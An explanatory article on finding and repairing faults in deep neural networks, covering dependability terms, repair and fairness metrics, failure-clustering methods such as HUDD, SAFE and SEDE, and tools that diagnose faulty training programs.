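# Evaluating the reliability of deep neural networks by finding and repairing their faults

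## What a fault in a neural network is, and why safety-critical software must find it

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by a training procedure, and only in small part from instructions written by a programmer. Such networks now help to steer cars and read medical scans. When one gives a wrong output, there may be no wrong line of code to correct. Engineers therefore look for the part of the training program, the data or the trained network that most likely caused the wrong outputs (fault localisation), then change that part so that the wrong outputs stop and the right ones remain (repair). Both practices are older than deep learning, and researchers began to adapt them from ordinary software to neural networks in about 2018. The strongest reason for doing so is the use of neural networks in safety-critical software, where a wrong output can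 injure someone.

### A small network and how it learns

A classifier of handwritten digits can illustrate most of the ideas. LeNet5 is a small network that sorts images of digits into ten classes, 0 to 9. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained it on 54,000 images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. It reached an accuracy of 97.90%, or about 105 mistakes on the 5,000 images they kept for testing.

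The network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b, a = f(z)

The inputs a₁, a₂ and so on are pixel brightnesses or the outputs of neurons in the previous layer. Each has its own weight w, b is a constant, and f is an activation function. A common choice, ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The result a is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. LeNet5's last layer has ten neurons, one for each digit, and the softmax function turns their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network outputs the digit with the highest probability. The classic version has roughly 60,000 weights.

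Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. For a classifier, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. Suppose an image shows a 4, and the network gives 0.6 to "9" and 0.3 to "4". The loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For a weight that joins hidden neuron i to output neuron j, the derivative is (pⱼ − tⱼ)aᵢ, where aᵢ is the hidden neuron's activation and tⱼ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. If the activation is 2, the derivative is 1.2 for the weight to "9" and −1.4 for the weight to "4". The training program subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. If that multiple is one hundredth,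 the weight to "9" falls by 0.012 and the weight to "4" rises by 0.014. The program sets every weight by repeating this process many times over all the training images, and nobody chooses any weight individually.

### Failure, error and fault

Dependability engineering, the discipline that deals with systems people must be able to rely on, has a settled vocabulary for things going wrong. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Take a brake controller with a wrong constant in one line of code. The constant is the fault, and it lies dormant until some input makes the program run that line. The wrong braking force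 then held in memory is the error. The car stopping too late is the failure. (Usage varies. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, follow another convention, in which "error" means the programmer's mistake.)

When the digit classifier labels a 4 as a 9, the failure is the wrong label, and the error is the pattern of activations that pushed the score for "9" too high. The fault is much harder to identify than the failure.

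The term "fault" is harder to apply to a neural network than to ordinary code. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) observe that people introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training, and its developers expect some of it. They leave open whether a misbehaving network can be said to contain a fault, and use the word for convenience.

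The network's behaviour is also spread over many weights, thousands of which contribute to each output. In ordinary code, a failing test runs some lines and skips others, which narrows the search for the fault. Morovati and colleagues point out that practically all the code of a deep learning component runs for every input. The activations are what differ from image to image.

The specification is also a problem. MNIST, for example, gives correct answers only for its own images. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) argues that, for Google Translate, an instruction to translate accurately is closer to a marketing slogan than to a specification. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) notes that in ordinary software a single input whose output breaks the specification counts as a bug, whereas people expect a learned model to make an occasional wrong prediction. *Accountability in an Algorithmic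 Society* (2022) reports that many experts would as readily call misclassification a feature of machine learning as a bug.

That last view goes too far, because the older vocabulary is looser than it looks. Avizienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for rather than by the document that describes it, and they accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". They define a fault as whatever somebody has judged to be the cause. These terms therefore still work for neural networks if the engineer first states a requirement, for instance that every test image must receive the class on its label. A wrong class is then a failure, but it doesn't necessarily come from a fault that can be removed. If the image is a smudge that two people would read differently, there may well be no such fault.

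### Where the fault can lie

A program-level fault is a mistake in the code or settings that train the network. Morovati and colleagues give a real case from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. A developer built a network to choose one of several classes but trained it with a loss function meant for yes-or-no decisions. The program ran without raising an error but performed badly, and the developer could not find the cause.

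*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) collects such cases from 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum discussions, and from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. The interviews yielded 226 of the 375 relevant faults, so public records alone would give a skewed picture. The taxonomy also covers data faults, such as training images that do not represent the inputs the network will receive. *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) traces how mistakes enter at each of nine stages of development, from choosing a model to monitoring it in use, and notes that even a small share of wrong labels can worsen the result.

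A model-level fault is a set of neurons or weights in the trained network that an engineer considers the cause of its failures. It may result from a fault earlier in development. In *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software*, Nakajima (2019) hypothesizes that faults in the training program cause measurable distortions in the trained model, and illustrates this on MNIST.

Hardware faults are a separate subject. Radiation or ageing can flip a bit in memory and so change a weight that training had set correctly. *Resilience of deep learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2024) reviews 85 articles on the problem. Researchers who study these faults assume that the network was sound before the fault occurred.

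One failure can have plausible causes at several of these levels. If the classifier reads 4s with closed tops as 9s, the training set may hold too few of them, training may have stopped too early, or a few weights into the "9" neuron may be too large. All three can be true at once. Which one counts as the fault depends partly on what the engineer can change. Someone who bought a finished network without its training data can change only the weights.

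### Reliability, safety and trustworthiness

Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service. Huang (2022), in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, uses a measurable definition, the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. For the digit classifier, the period is a number of images, and the environment is the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs it will receive in use.

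If the classifier fails on each image independently with probability 0.021, its chance of reading 100 images without a failure is 0.979¹⁰⁰, or about 12%. In avionics, designers have worked to a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹, according to the course slides *Dependability foundations*. The input profile also affects reliability. Suppose the classifier fails on 6% of 4s and 9s and about 1.1% of the other digits, which averages 2.1% when all ten digits are equally common. At a site where half the digits are 4s and 9s, the same network fails on about 3.6%. Test accuracy therefore estimates reliability only at sites whose inputs resemble the test set. Bolchini and colleagues warn that in deep learning, "reliability" often means only the ability to produce correct results.

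Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. It is a property of the whole system because the same mistake can have different consequences in different systems. Misreading a digit delays a letter if the digit is on an envelope but could kill someone if it is on a speed-limit sign. A safe system can also be unreliable, as with a car that is very safe because it never leaves the garage but provides no service.

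Avizienis and colleagues treat trustworthiness as essentially equivalent to dependability, the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Dependability differs from reliability because it requires justification. A network might fail very rarely while nobody has good enough evidence to rely on it. Huang asks for explanation as well as certification.

### What a failure rate leaves out

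The failure rate alone does not show whether failures are isolated or systematic. Two classifiers may each make 105 mistakes in 5,000 images, but one's mistakes are scattered over odd smudges, while 60 of the other's are on 4s with closed tops. Anyone who writes 4s that way will repeatedly encounter failures with the second classifier. Those failures are not independent, so the calculation with 0.979¹⁰⁰ no longer holds. Similarly, if a car's network fails in low sun, taking a vote over ten successive camera frames does not help when the network misreads all ten for the same reason.

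Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to count the reasons for a network's errors. They took a less accurate LeNet-5 that misclassified 1,215 MNIST test images, described each of those images by its visual features and its true and predicted classes, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar failures. The algorithm found 85 clusters, each of which they treated as one fault, and left 58 images unclustered.

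To check whether the failures in a cluster share a cause, they used two networks that classify small colour photographs. They added 85% of one cluster's images to the training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15%. On average, the retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images correctly, against 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. This is fair evidence that many failures are systematic and can be repaired together, but it covers only the ten largest clusters for each network. The gains in other clusters may also be partly luck, because the original network got all of those images wrong and almost any retrained network would get some of them right.

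Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, use the same method because they consider raw failure counts highly misleading for comparing tests. They estimate 319 faults in one network for the colour photographs and 5,801 in a network for ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes. These totals depend on the clustering algorithm's settings as well as on the network, so it is safer to treat them as a rough measure of how varied the failures are than as an exact count of faults.

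The failure rate also doesn't show whether a failure can be repaired, or what damage the repair would do. Suppose a repair corrects 30 of the 105 mistakes but breaks 25 images that the old network read correctly. The failure rate falls from 2.1% to 2.0%, but there are now 25 regressions, also called negative flips, on inputs that users had reason to think safe. You et al. give the example of doctors who have learned to work with a diagnostic model's weaknesses. When an update introduces new ones, the doctors' old habits can lead them to a misdiagnosis.

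### The cycle of evaluation and repair

Dependability engineers distinguish fault forecasting, which estimates how many faults remain and what effects they will have, from fault removal. Evaluating a network by locating and repairing its faults combines the two in a cycle.

1. The engineer states a requirement (correct classes, say, or robustness, fairness or privacy), runs the network on many inputs, and sorts them into a passing set and a failing set.
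2. A localisation method compares the two sets. Many methods give each neuron or weight a suspiciousness score, a number for how strongly it is associated with the failures.
3. The engineer changes the suspected part: the training program, the data, the weights or the structure of the network.
4. The engineer tests the new network on inputs that played no part in the repair. The repair rate is the share of previously failing inputs that it now gets right. The engineer counts regressions too, and estimates reliability again for the expected operational profile.

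The final test must use data that played no part in the repair. A study by You and colleagues used 5,000 digit images for repair and another 5,000 for the final test, because some earlier studies had used part of the test set to make the repair, which makes the result look better than it is. If the new network is still not good enough, the cycle starts again, perhaps at another level, with new training data instead of altered weights.

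A common claim is that repair succeeds only as far as localisation is accurate. This is nearly obvious for ordinary code, where patching a correct line usually leaves the bug in place. It is much less obvious for a network with 60,000 weights, because many different settings of the weights give the same outputs, and changing weights that are not at fault may cancel the effect of those that are. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the localisation was right, and the claim needs to be tested separately.

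### From programs to networks

Most of the methods for finding and repairing faults in neural networks come from work on ordinary software. Spectrum-based localisation records which lines each test runs and flags those that failing tests run but passing tests mostly do not. Mutation-based localisation changes one line at a time and checks which tests give a different result. Automated program repair generates many candidate patches and keeps those that pass the tests.

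The earliest tools that *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites date from 2018. They include MODE, which compares a network's internal states to select inputs for retraining, and DeepMutation, which brought mutation testing to deep learning. In 2019, DeepFault applied spectrum-based fault localization to neurons instead of lines of code. In the same year, Sohn and colleagues introduced Arachne, which uses the generate-and-test approach from program repair. It selects suspect weights, partly by their loss gradient, and searches for new values that correct the network's behavior on failing inputs while preserving it on passing ones.

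Over the same period, other research looked for faults in the training program. *DeepLocalize* (2021) checks the numbers in each layer during training and reports where they first go wrong. Morovati and colleagues explain why the older techniques work poorly on training programs. Mutation, for instance, requires retraining the network for every altered program. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) examines large language models for both locating and repairing faults. Research on trained networks also continues, including *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), whose title refers to a rule from game theory for sharing credit among players.

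You et al. count 36 methods for fixing trained models, 72% of them published in software engineering or formal methods venues. Industry has been slow to adopt them. Nguyen et al. find that debugging research has yet to address 70.3% of the problems that developers raised in interviews. An interview study cited by You et al. gives two reasons why practitioners don't use the repair methods. Published evaluations use different data and set-ups, so nobody can tell which method works best, and practitioners fear that a network repaired for accuracy will lose something else they need.

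## Choosing what to measure and collecting the failures

Before searching a network for a fault, an engineer must turn a complaint such as "it is unfair" or "it leaks private data" into a test with a yes-or-no answer. This is easy for the digit classifier, because the class is either right or wrong. A network that marks points on a driver's face always has some error, so the engineer has to choose how much counts as a failure. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) counted an image as a failure if the points were on average more than four pixels out of place. A limit of six pixels would have produced a smaller set of failures, and perhaps led to a different fault.

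### Accuracy, repair rate and negative flips

Let M be the old network, M′ the repaired one, y the correct class of an input x, and N the number of test inputs. Writing #{…} for the number of inputs that meet a condition, the three basic measures are:

accuracy = #{M′(x) = y} / N

repair rate = #{M(x) ≠ y and M′(x) = y} / #{M(x) ≠ y}

negative flip rate = #{M(x) = y and M′(x) ≠ y} / N

You and colleagues print the repair rate with N as its denominator, which cannot be what they computed. Their digit classifier fails on 2.10% of the test images, so the printed formula could never give more than 2.10%. They report 22.54% for DeepRepair, a method that retrains a network on images made to resemble its failures. That figure makes sense only as a share of the failing images. A small calculation confirms it. Every change in accuracy comes from images that the repair corrected or broke, so

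change in accuracy = (1 − old accuracy) × repair rate − negative flip rate

For DeepRepair, the right-hand side is 0.021 × 22.54% − 0.37%, or about 0.10 percentage points, and the reported accuracy rose by 0.11 points. In a test set of 5,000 images, the method corrected about 24 predictions and broke 18 or 19.

The precision of a repair rate depends on the number of failing images, which may be small even when the test set is large. With 105 failures, each image changes the rate by almost one percentage point, and DeepRepair's rate had a standard deviation of about 5 points over three runs.

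The negative flip rate also has two versions. You et al. first define it as the probability that the repaired network fails on an input, given that the original network got it right. They then compute it as the share of all inputs that the original network got right and the repaired one gets wrong. The two versions are nearly equal when the original network is 97.90% accurate, but when it is 65.54% accurate, the first is about 50% higher.

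### Robustness, fairness and privacy

A robust network keeps its correct answer when an input changes slightly. To test this, an attack algorithm looks for a small change that makes the network fail. If x′ is the altered input, then

attack success rate = #{M(x) = y and M(x′) ≠ y} / #{M(x) = y}

The attack success rate means little without the size of change allowed, which You and colleagues limit to 0.15 for digits and 0.007 for ImageNet. It also depends on the attack, and a low rate may show only that the attack was weak. They again print N as the denominator, and the figures again don't fit. One repaired network classifies about 66% of its unaltered images correctly but has an attack success rate of about 81%, which is impossible under the printed formula. Either they divided by a smaller number or they counted images that the network already got wrong. Anyone comparing rates from different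 papers needs to know how each was calculated.

Group fairness concerns how a network treats groups of people, such as men and women. The average absolute odds difference compares two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, on a decision with a favourable outcome:

AAOD = ½ ( |P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=0)| + |P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1)| )

Y is the correct decision, Ŷ is the network's, and 1 is the favourable decision. Suppose a network shortlists 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in one group, and 84% and 14% in the other. The AAOD is ½(0.04 + 0.06) = 0.05. Comparing the network's accuracy on the two groups would be simpler, but its accuracy may be the same for both even if it shortlists too many applicants from one group and too few from the other.

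Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people. The usual test changes only the protected attribute, such as sex or race, and checks whether the decision changes:

individual unfairness rate = #{M(x*) ≠ M(x) for some x* that differs from x only in the protected attribute} / N

This test needs no correct labels, so a network that is wrong about everyone in the same way passes. It is easy to run on a table of applicants, where the attribute is one column, but much harder on photographs, because a person's race is not stored in any single pixel.

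Privacy measures take the side of an attacker. In membership inference, the attacker guesses whether a given example was in the training set. The attacker's advantage is

advantage = P(guess "member" | member) − P(guess "member" | non-member)

Blind guessing scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. The crudest attack is to guess "member" whenever the network gives the right answer, and its advantage is simply training accuracy minus accuracy on other data. One of the networks in the study by Fahmy and colleagues reads the pose of a driver's head. It gets 94.45% of its training images right but only 44.07% of its test images, so this attack would have an advantage of about 0.50. (Part of the gap arises because the test images show a different face. The faces are also simulated, so nobody's privacy is at stake.)

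Extraction is a more serious breach, in which the attacker recovers the training data itself:

extraction rate = training items recovered / training items the attacker tried to recover

An attacker might give a language model the start of a private letter from its training data and see whether the model completes it. The attack's success rate is higher when the tester allows more attempts or defines a match more loosely.

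What goes in the failing set therefore depends on the requirement. For correctness, the set holds single inputs. For robustness and individual fairness it holds pairs of inputs, and for privacy it holds training examples that an attacker can identify or recover. No single decision violates group fairness, so the engineer has to choose which inputs to count as failures. They might choose the wrongly rejected members of the worse-treated group, but a different choice could lead to different neurons.

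### Four sets of data

Ordinary machine learning uses three sets of data, and repair adds a fourth. Developers fit the original weights on the training set. The repair set contains the failures, along with passing inputs for comparison. Developers use the validation set to choose between candidate repairs and their settings, and the test set to measure the chosen repair once, at the end. For example, You et al. kept 6,000 digit images for validation alone.

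If repair and test images overlap, the result can be worthless. In the extreme case, a patch that memorised the right answers for all 105 failing test images would have a repair rate of 100% but would help with no other image. Real repairs fall somewhere between memorising and learning, and we can only tell where by testing them on new images.

Using test data to choose between versions of a network does less damage but is easier to overlook. Suppose an engineer retrains a network three times and all three versions are truly 51% accurate. On 500 test images, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the three versions make their mistakes independently, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. This excess is smaller if they fail on the same images, and it grows as the engineer tries more versions. Choosing the version on the validation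 set avoids this bias in the test score.

The validation set must also contain only data the network has not seen. For ImageNet, You and colleagues used a pretrained network and drew 50,000 validation images from the ImageNet training set, which the network had presumably already seen. Their test images came from elsewhere, so the final scores are still valid, but the validation set may have been a poor basis for choosing the best repair.

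A random split can also leak information from the training set into the test set. The head-pose network was trained on six simulated faces, and Fahmy and colleagues tested it on a seventh, because it will have to work for drivers who were not in the training data. With the same faces in both sets, the test accuracy would probably have been much higher than 44.07%, but it would have been a poor measure of how well the network works for a new driver.

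### Why failures need sorting before anyone looks for neurons

A failing set usually mixes several causes, which makes each one harder to detect. Suppose 60 of the 105 misread digits are 4s with closed tops, and one neuron is active on 90% of those but on only 10% of all other images. The share of images on which it is active is then 80 percentage points higher for the closed 4s than for the passing set, but only 46 points higher for the failing set as a whole. If only 5 of the 105 failures were closed 4s, the gap between the failing and passing sets would be about 4 points, hardly more than chance.

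Different causes can also call for opposite changes. If the network reads closed 4s as 9s, an engineer might lower a weight into the "9" neuron, but if it reads open 9s as 4s, the engineer might raise that same weight. If the engineer pools both kinds of failure, the corrections partly cancel. Clustering experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues support treating such failures separately, because retraining on one cluster corrected far more held-out failures from that cluster than from others.

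Some failures come from the list of classes rather than from faulty neurons. Fahmy and colleagues studied a network that sorts a driver's gaze into eight directions, from top left to bottom right. In one group of its failures, the eyes were looking straight ahead, which was not one of the eight classes, so no setting of the weights could have given the right answer. A search for faulty neurons would still have returned some.

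Safety engineers have another reason to sort failures, because the automotive standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 require them to identify the situations in which a system may be unsafe. The simulator behind the gaze network produces few images of a head turned all the way to one side, so the network could fail on most of them and still have excellent average accuracy.

### HUDD: grouping failures by what the network relied on

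Fahmy and colleagues worked with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors, to build HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs). It is based on the idea that two failures with the same cause should involve the same neurons in similar proportions.

The method starts with relevance heatmaps. For every failing test image, HUDD takes the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that produced it. Neuron i in one layer receives relevance from each neuron k in the next:

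Rᵢ = Σₖ (zᵢₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) Rₖ, where zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ⁺

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation and wᵢₖ⁺ is its weight to neuron k, counted only if positive. If two neurons contribute 2 and 1 to an output with relevance 0.6, they receive relevances of 0.4 and 0.2. The relevances of all the neurons in a layer form the layer's heatmap. For one layer of the gaze network, the heatmap has 169 × 256 values.

To cluster the failing images, HUDD rescales their heatmaps and measures the Euclidean distance between every pair. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. It stops at the number of clusters beyond which having more would make the images in each cluster only slightly more similar. HUDD does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. Inner layers often work better than raw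 pixels because they filter out irrelevant details such as the background.

An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and decides what they have in common. For the gaze network, two clusters showed eyes looking near the boundary between two directions, one showed closed or nearly closed eyes, one showed unlikely face positions that the simulator should not have produced, and one showed eyes looking straight ahead. More training images can help with the boundary cases, but the others require a new class or a better simulator.

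The last stage chooses images for retraining. The engineer collects a large pool of new, unlabelled images, and HUDD picks those whose heatmaps lie closest to a failing image. Each cluster C has a quota:

quota = 0.3 × test set size × (1 − test accuracy) × (share of failures in C)

The factor 0.3 reflects the labelling budget. The engineer labels only the chosen images, and HUDD duplicates those from small clusters until all clusters are the same size. Training then resumes from the old weights on the original data plus the new images.

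### What HUDD found in six networks

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks, four of them for products under development at IEE. The table gives their results alongside those of SAFE, a later variant. The baseline is the better of two simpler methods that retrain on randomly chosen new images, with the same number of images to label.

| Network | Failing test images | Clusters, HUDD / SAFE | Accuracy before | Baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
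|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 / 25 | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 / 26 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 / 24 | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 / 64 | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 / 2 | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 / 9 | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |

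To test whether the clusters were meaningful, the researchers used the simulator settings that produced each image. They listed values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes, and checked whether each cluster gathered around one of them. This was true of 13 of 15 clusters for gaze, 15 of 17 for head pose, and only 8 of 14 for open and closed eyes. The other two head-pose clusters showed white teeth, which no training image had. Because the researchers chose the list themselves, these results are evidence of plausible causes but don't prove that the network failed for those reasons.

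Most of the large gains from retraining come from having more data. HUDD beat the random baselines by between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Even this margin may be inflated, because HUDD clusters the failures in the test set, picks new images that resemble them, and then measures accuracy on the same test set. No test image enters the training data, but the test set affects which images HUDD picks, while the random baselines don't use it to pick theirs. The bias should be small for gaze, with 132,630 test images, and larger for head pose, with 2,825.

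The baseline that retrains only on new failures may also have been unusually weak. HUDD assumes that the new images fail about as often as the test images, which for head pose would mean about 269 failures in 481 randomly chosen images, but the paper's own count averages about 13. This baseline therefore had about 13 different images to learn from, copied many times.

The stronger argument for HUDD is that it saves labour in diagnosis. An engineer who looks at five images per cluster inspects between 1.5% and 23% of the failing images instead of all of them.

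### SAFE: grouping failures by appearance

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which a company that buys a finished one may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, which doesn't need that access. SAFE uses a separate network, already trained on ImageNet, to turn each failing image into 512 numbers that describe its appearance, then reduces these to 256 with principal component analysis. The DBSCAN algorithm then treats every dense region of similar images as a cluster, whatever its shape.

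SAFE's clusters covered more of the listed trouble values than HUDD's, for instance 92% against 71% for gaze. Describing the gaze images took SAFE about 3 minutes, while HUDD's heatmaps took 65. But SAFE uses DBSCAN, which discards isolated images as noise, so SAFE can miss a cause with very few examples. SAFE also leaves out new images that resemble no failure in the test set, on the grounds that they would not raise test accuracy. This makes sense only if the test set already contains every kind of failure that matters.

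The same study tested the assumption that five images per cluster are enough. Nineteen doctoral students tried to identify what the images in a cluster had in common. With five images, 89% of the answers were correct, compared with 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen, though the differences may be due to chance. The students chose from a list of possible causes, which is easier than thinking of the cause unprompted, as an engineer must.

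Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues later compared 99 combinations of methods in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), using failures whose causes they had created, such as poor lighting or a badly set camera. In clusters from the best combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images shared a cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. These combinations did well even on causes behind fewer than 10% of the failures. This is better evidence than the trouble values because the researchers knew the causes, but failures in ordinary use may have several causes at once and be harder to separate.

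### SEDE: describing the failures in words and numbers

HUDD and SAFE cluster only failing images. If every image in a cluster shows a blue-eyed driver with a turned head, an engineer cannot tell from the cluster alone whether the eye color or the turn matters. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with SEDE, which adds passing images for contrast.

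SEDE takes each HUDD cluster of real photographs and searches a simulator's settings for artificial images that produce similar heatmaps. It then looks for varied images of this kind that the network gets wrong and, for each one, a nearly identical image that it gets right. A rule-learning algorithm compares the settings of the two sets and produces a rule describing the difference, for example that the network fails when the head turns more than 50.34 degrees. An engineer can use the rule to estimate how often that situation will occur on the road.

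The researchers tested SEDE on two head-pose networks and one facial-landmark network. It produced rules for 26 of 31 clusters. One of the other five clusters may have depended on jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. The researchers then generated 500 new images matching each rule. In 25 of the 26 cases, accuracy on these images was significantly lower than on random simulated images. In one case it was 6.2%, compared with 87.0% on the random images. A few of the differences were modest, and all the test images were simulated, so the test does not show that the rules hold equally well for photographs.

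Retraining on images generated from the rules raised accuracy on real photographs by 4.5, 6.1 and 18.7 points. These figures are somewhat too high, because SEDE retrains each network three times and keeps the version with the best test accuracy. The two head-pose networks had only 500 test photographs, all of one person, and picking the best of three could alone account for almost 2 points of their gains. The comparison with other methods is more reliable, because HUDD and random retraining had the same three attempts and SEDE still beat the better of them by 6 to 10 points. The searches are slow, with average times adding up to 80 hours with the simpler of two simulators and 400 with the more detailed one.

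## Finding and fixing faults in the training program

An engineer can reasonably look for a fault in the weights or the data when a network fails mainly on one kind of input, such as 4s with closed tops, because most of its behaviour is sound. If the network does badly on everything, the training program is a better place to start. One digit classifier in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* classifies only 10% of its test images correctly, no better than guessing, because of a single wrong choice in its training program. The correct program produces a network that classifies 99% correctly. Ranking the bad network's neurons would not help, since hardly any of them have learned anything.

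Most faults in the training program are wrong hyperparameters, the values a developer chooses before training. The learning rate is the small number by which each training step multiplies the gradient before subtracting it from the weights. The number of epochs is the number of passes through the training data, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each update. The developer also chooses the loss function, the activation functions, the layers, the starting weights and the optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into changes in the weights. A poor choice usually raises no error message, so the developer sees only that the network performs badly.

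### Tools that watch the training run

DeepLocalize uses a callback, a piece of code that the training library runs at fixed points, such as after every batch. The callback records the loss, weights, gradients and activations, and DeepLocalize compares them with known symptoms of training problems. It reports the layer, the iteration and whether the symptom appeared in the forward phase, when the network computes its output, or the backward phase, when the program computes the gradient. It does not tell the developer which setting to change, so Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparison of tools in *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks*.

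DeepDiagnosis, its successor, detects more symptoms and gives advice for many of them. One symptom is a vanishing gradient. The gradient for an early layer is a product with a factor for every later layer, and the sigmoid, an older activation function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, contributes a factor of at most 0.25. Ignoring the weights, ten sigmoid layers multiply the gradient by at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth, so the first layer barely changes. When DeepDiagnosis detects this, it stops the training and advises the developer to add or delete a layer or to replace the sigmoid. The developer still has to choose among these fixes. Other messages, such as "Numerical Error in delta Weights", come with no advice.

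UMLAUT combines the same kind of monitoring with checks on the program itself. Its ten heuristics come from textbooks, lecture notes, library documentation and blogs. Some check whether the activation functions suit the task, and others look for a badly chosen learning rate or for validation accuracy above 95% after the third epoch, which is often unrealistically high. It was tested with 15 people and six injected bugs, mainly to learn whether developers found it useful.

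### Tools that use rules, mutations or past faults

Neuralint checks a training program without running it. It turns the program into a graph of layers and settings and checks the graph against 23 rules. One rule forbids giving all the weights in a layer the same starting value. If two neurons start with identical weights, they usually compute the same activation and receive the same gradient, so their weights change by the same amount and stay identical throughout training. Other rules are closer to good practice, for instance that fully connected layers should get smaller towards the output, and a program can break them and still train well.

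DeepFD replaces hand-written rules with three standard classifiers, trained on data from training runs of working programs and of versions with up to five injected faults each. The faults were of five kinds: a wrong loss function, optimiser, learning rate or activation function, or too few epochs. The classifiers' inputs are 160 features computed from each run, such as the variance and skewness of the recorded values. To diagnose a new program, DeepFD trains it many times, runs the classifiers on the results, and reports every fault type that any of them predicts. It does not identify which layer has the wrong activation function, or whether the learning rate is too high or too low.

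Mutation testing can also locate faults. To avoid retraining for every mutation, deepmufl alters the trained network instead of the program, for example by changing the activation function of one layer. A layer gets a high suspiciousness score if mutating it corrects wrong outputs and breaks few correct ones. The method works best for faults that show up in a particular layer. It has more difficulty with a missing preprocessing step, because preprocessing happens outside the network.

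FL4Deep, by Morovati and colleagues, covers more of the development pipeline, including the data and the surrounding code. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) write in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* that FL4Deep combines evidence from the program and from its execution in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and uses the graph to rank the likely causes.

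### How often the tools find the fault

Each team reported good results for its tool but used its own test programs. DeepDiagnosis identified 87% of the faulty models in one collection and 68% in another, and Neuralint found 71% of the faults in 34 real programs. Humbatova and colleagues ran DeepFD, DeepDiagnosis, Neuralint and UMLAUT on the same 33 faulty programs. They took 17 from DeepCrime, a tool that injects realistic faults into working programs, and 16 from public collections of real faults.

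Usable real faults were hard to find. Of the 58 programs used to evaluate DeepFD, only nine reproduced the reported fault and its fix. A wider search covered 490 faults in five collections. Only 58 of these matched their original reports and used realistic data, and 18 of those behaved consistently over 20 runs. Removing crashes, duplicates and one program that no tool could handle left seven more usable faults. Many earlier success rates were therefore measured on programs that may not contain the fault their label describes.

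The researchers scored each tool by comparing the fault types it named with those that the known fix, or reference fix, corrected:

recall = correct fault types named / fault types in the reference fix

precision = correct fault types named / all fault types named

DeepFD had the highest average recall, 0.33. Neuralint and UMLAUT each had 0.19, and DeepDiagnosis scored lower. Limited coverage explains only part of DeepFD's low recall. Of the benchmark's 53 faults, 38 belong to the five types that DeepFD can report, so its recall could not exceed about 0.72, but it missed more than half of the faults it was built to find. Its lead over the other tools depends on lenient scoring, because it gets credit for reporting "activation function" without naming a layer. If the five programs where this mattered are excluded, its recall falls to 0.20.

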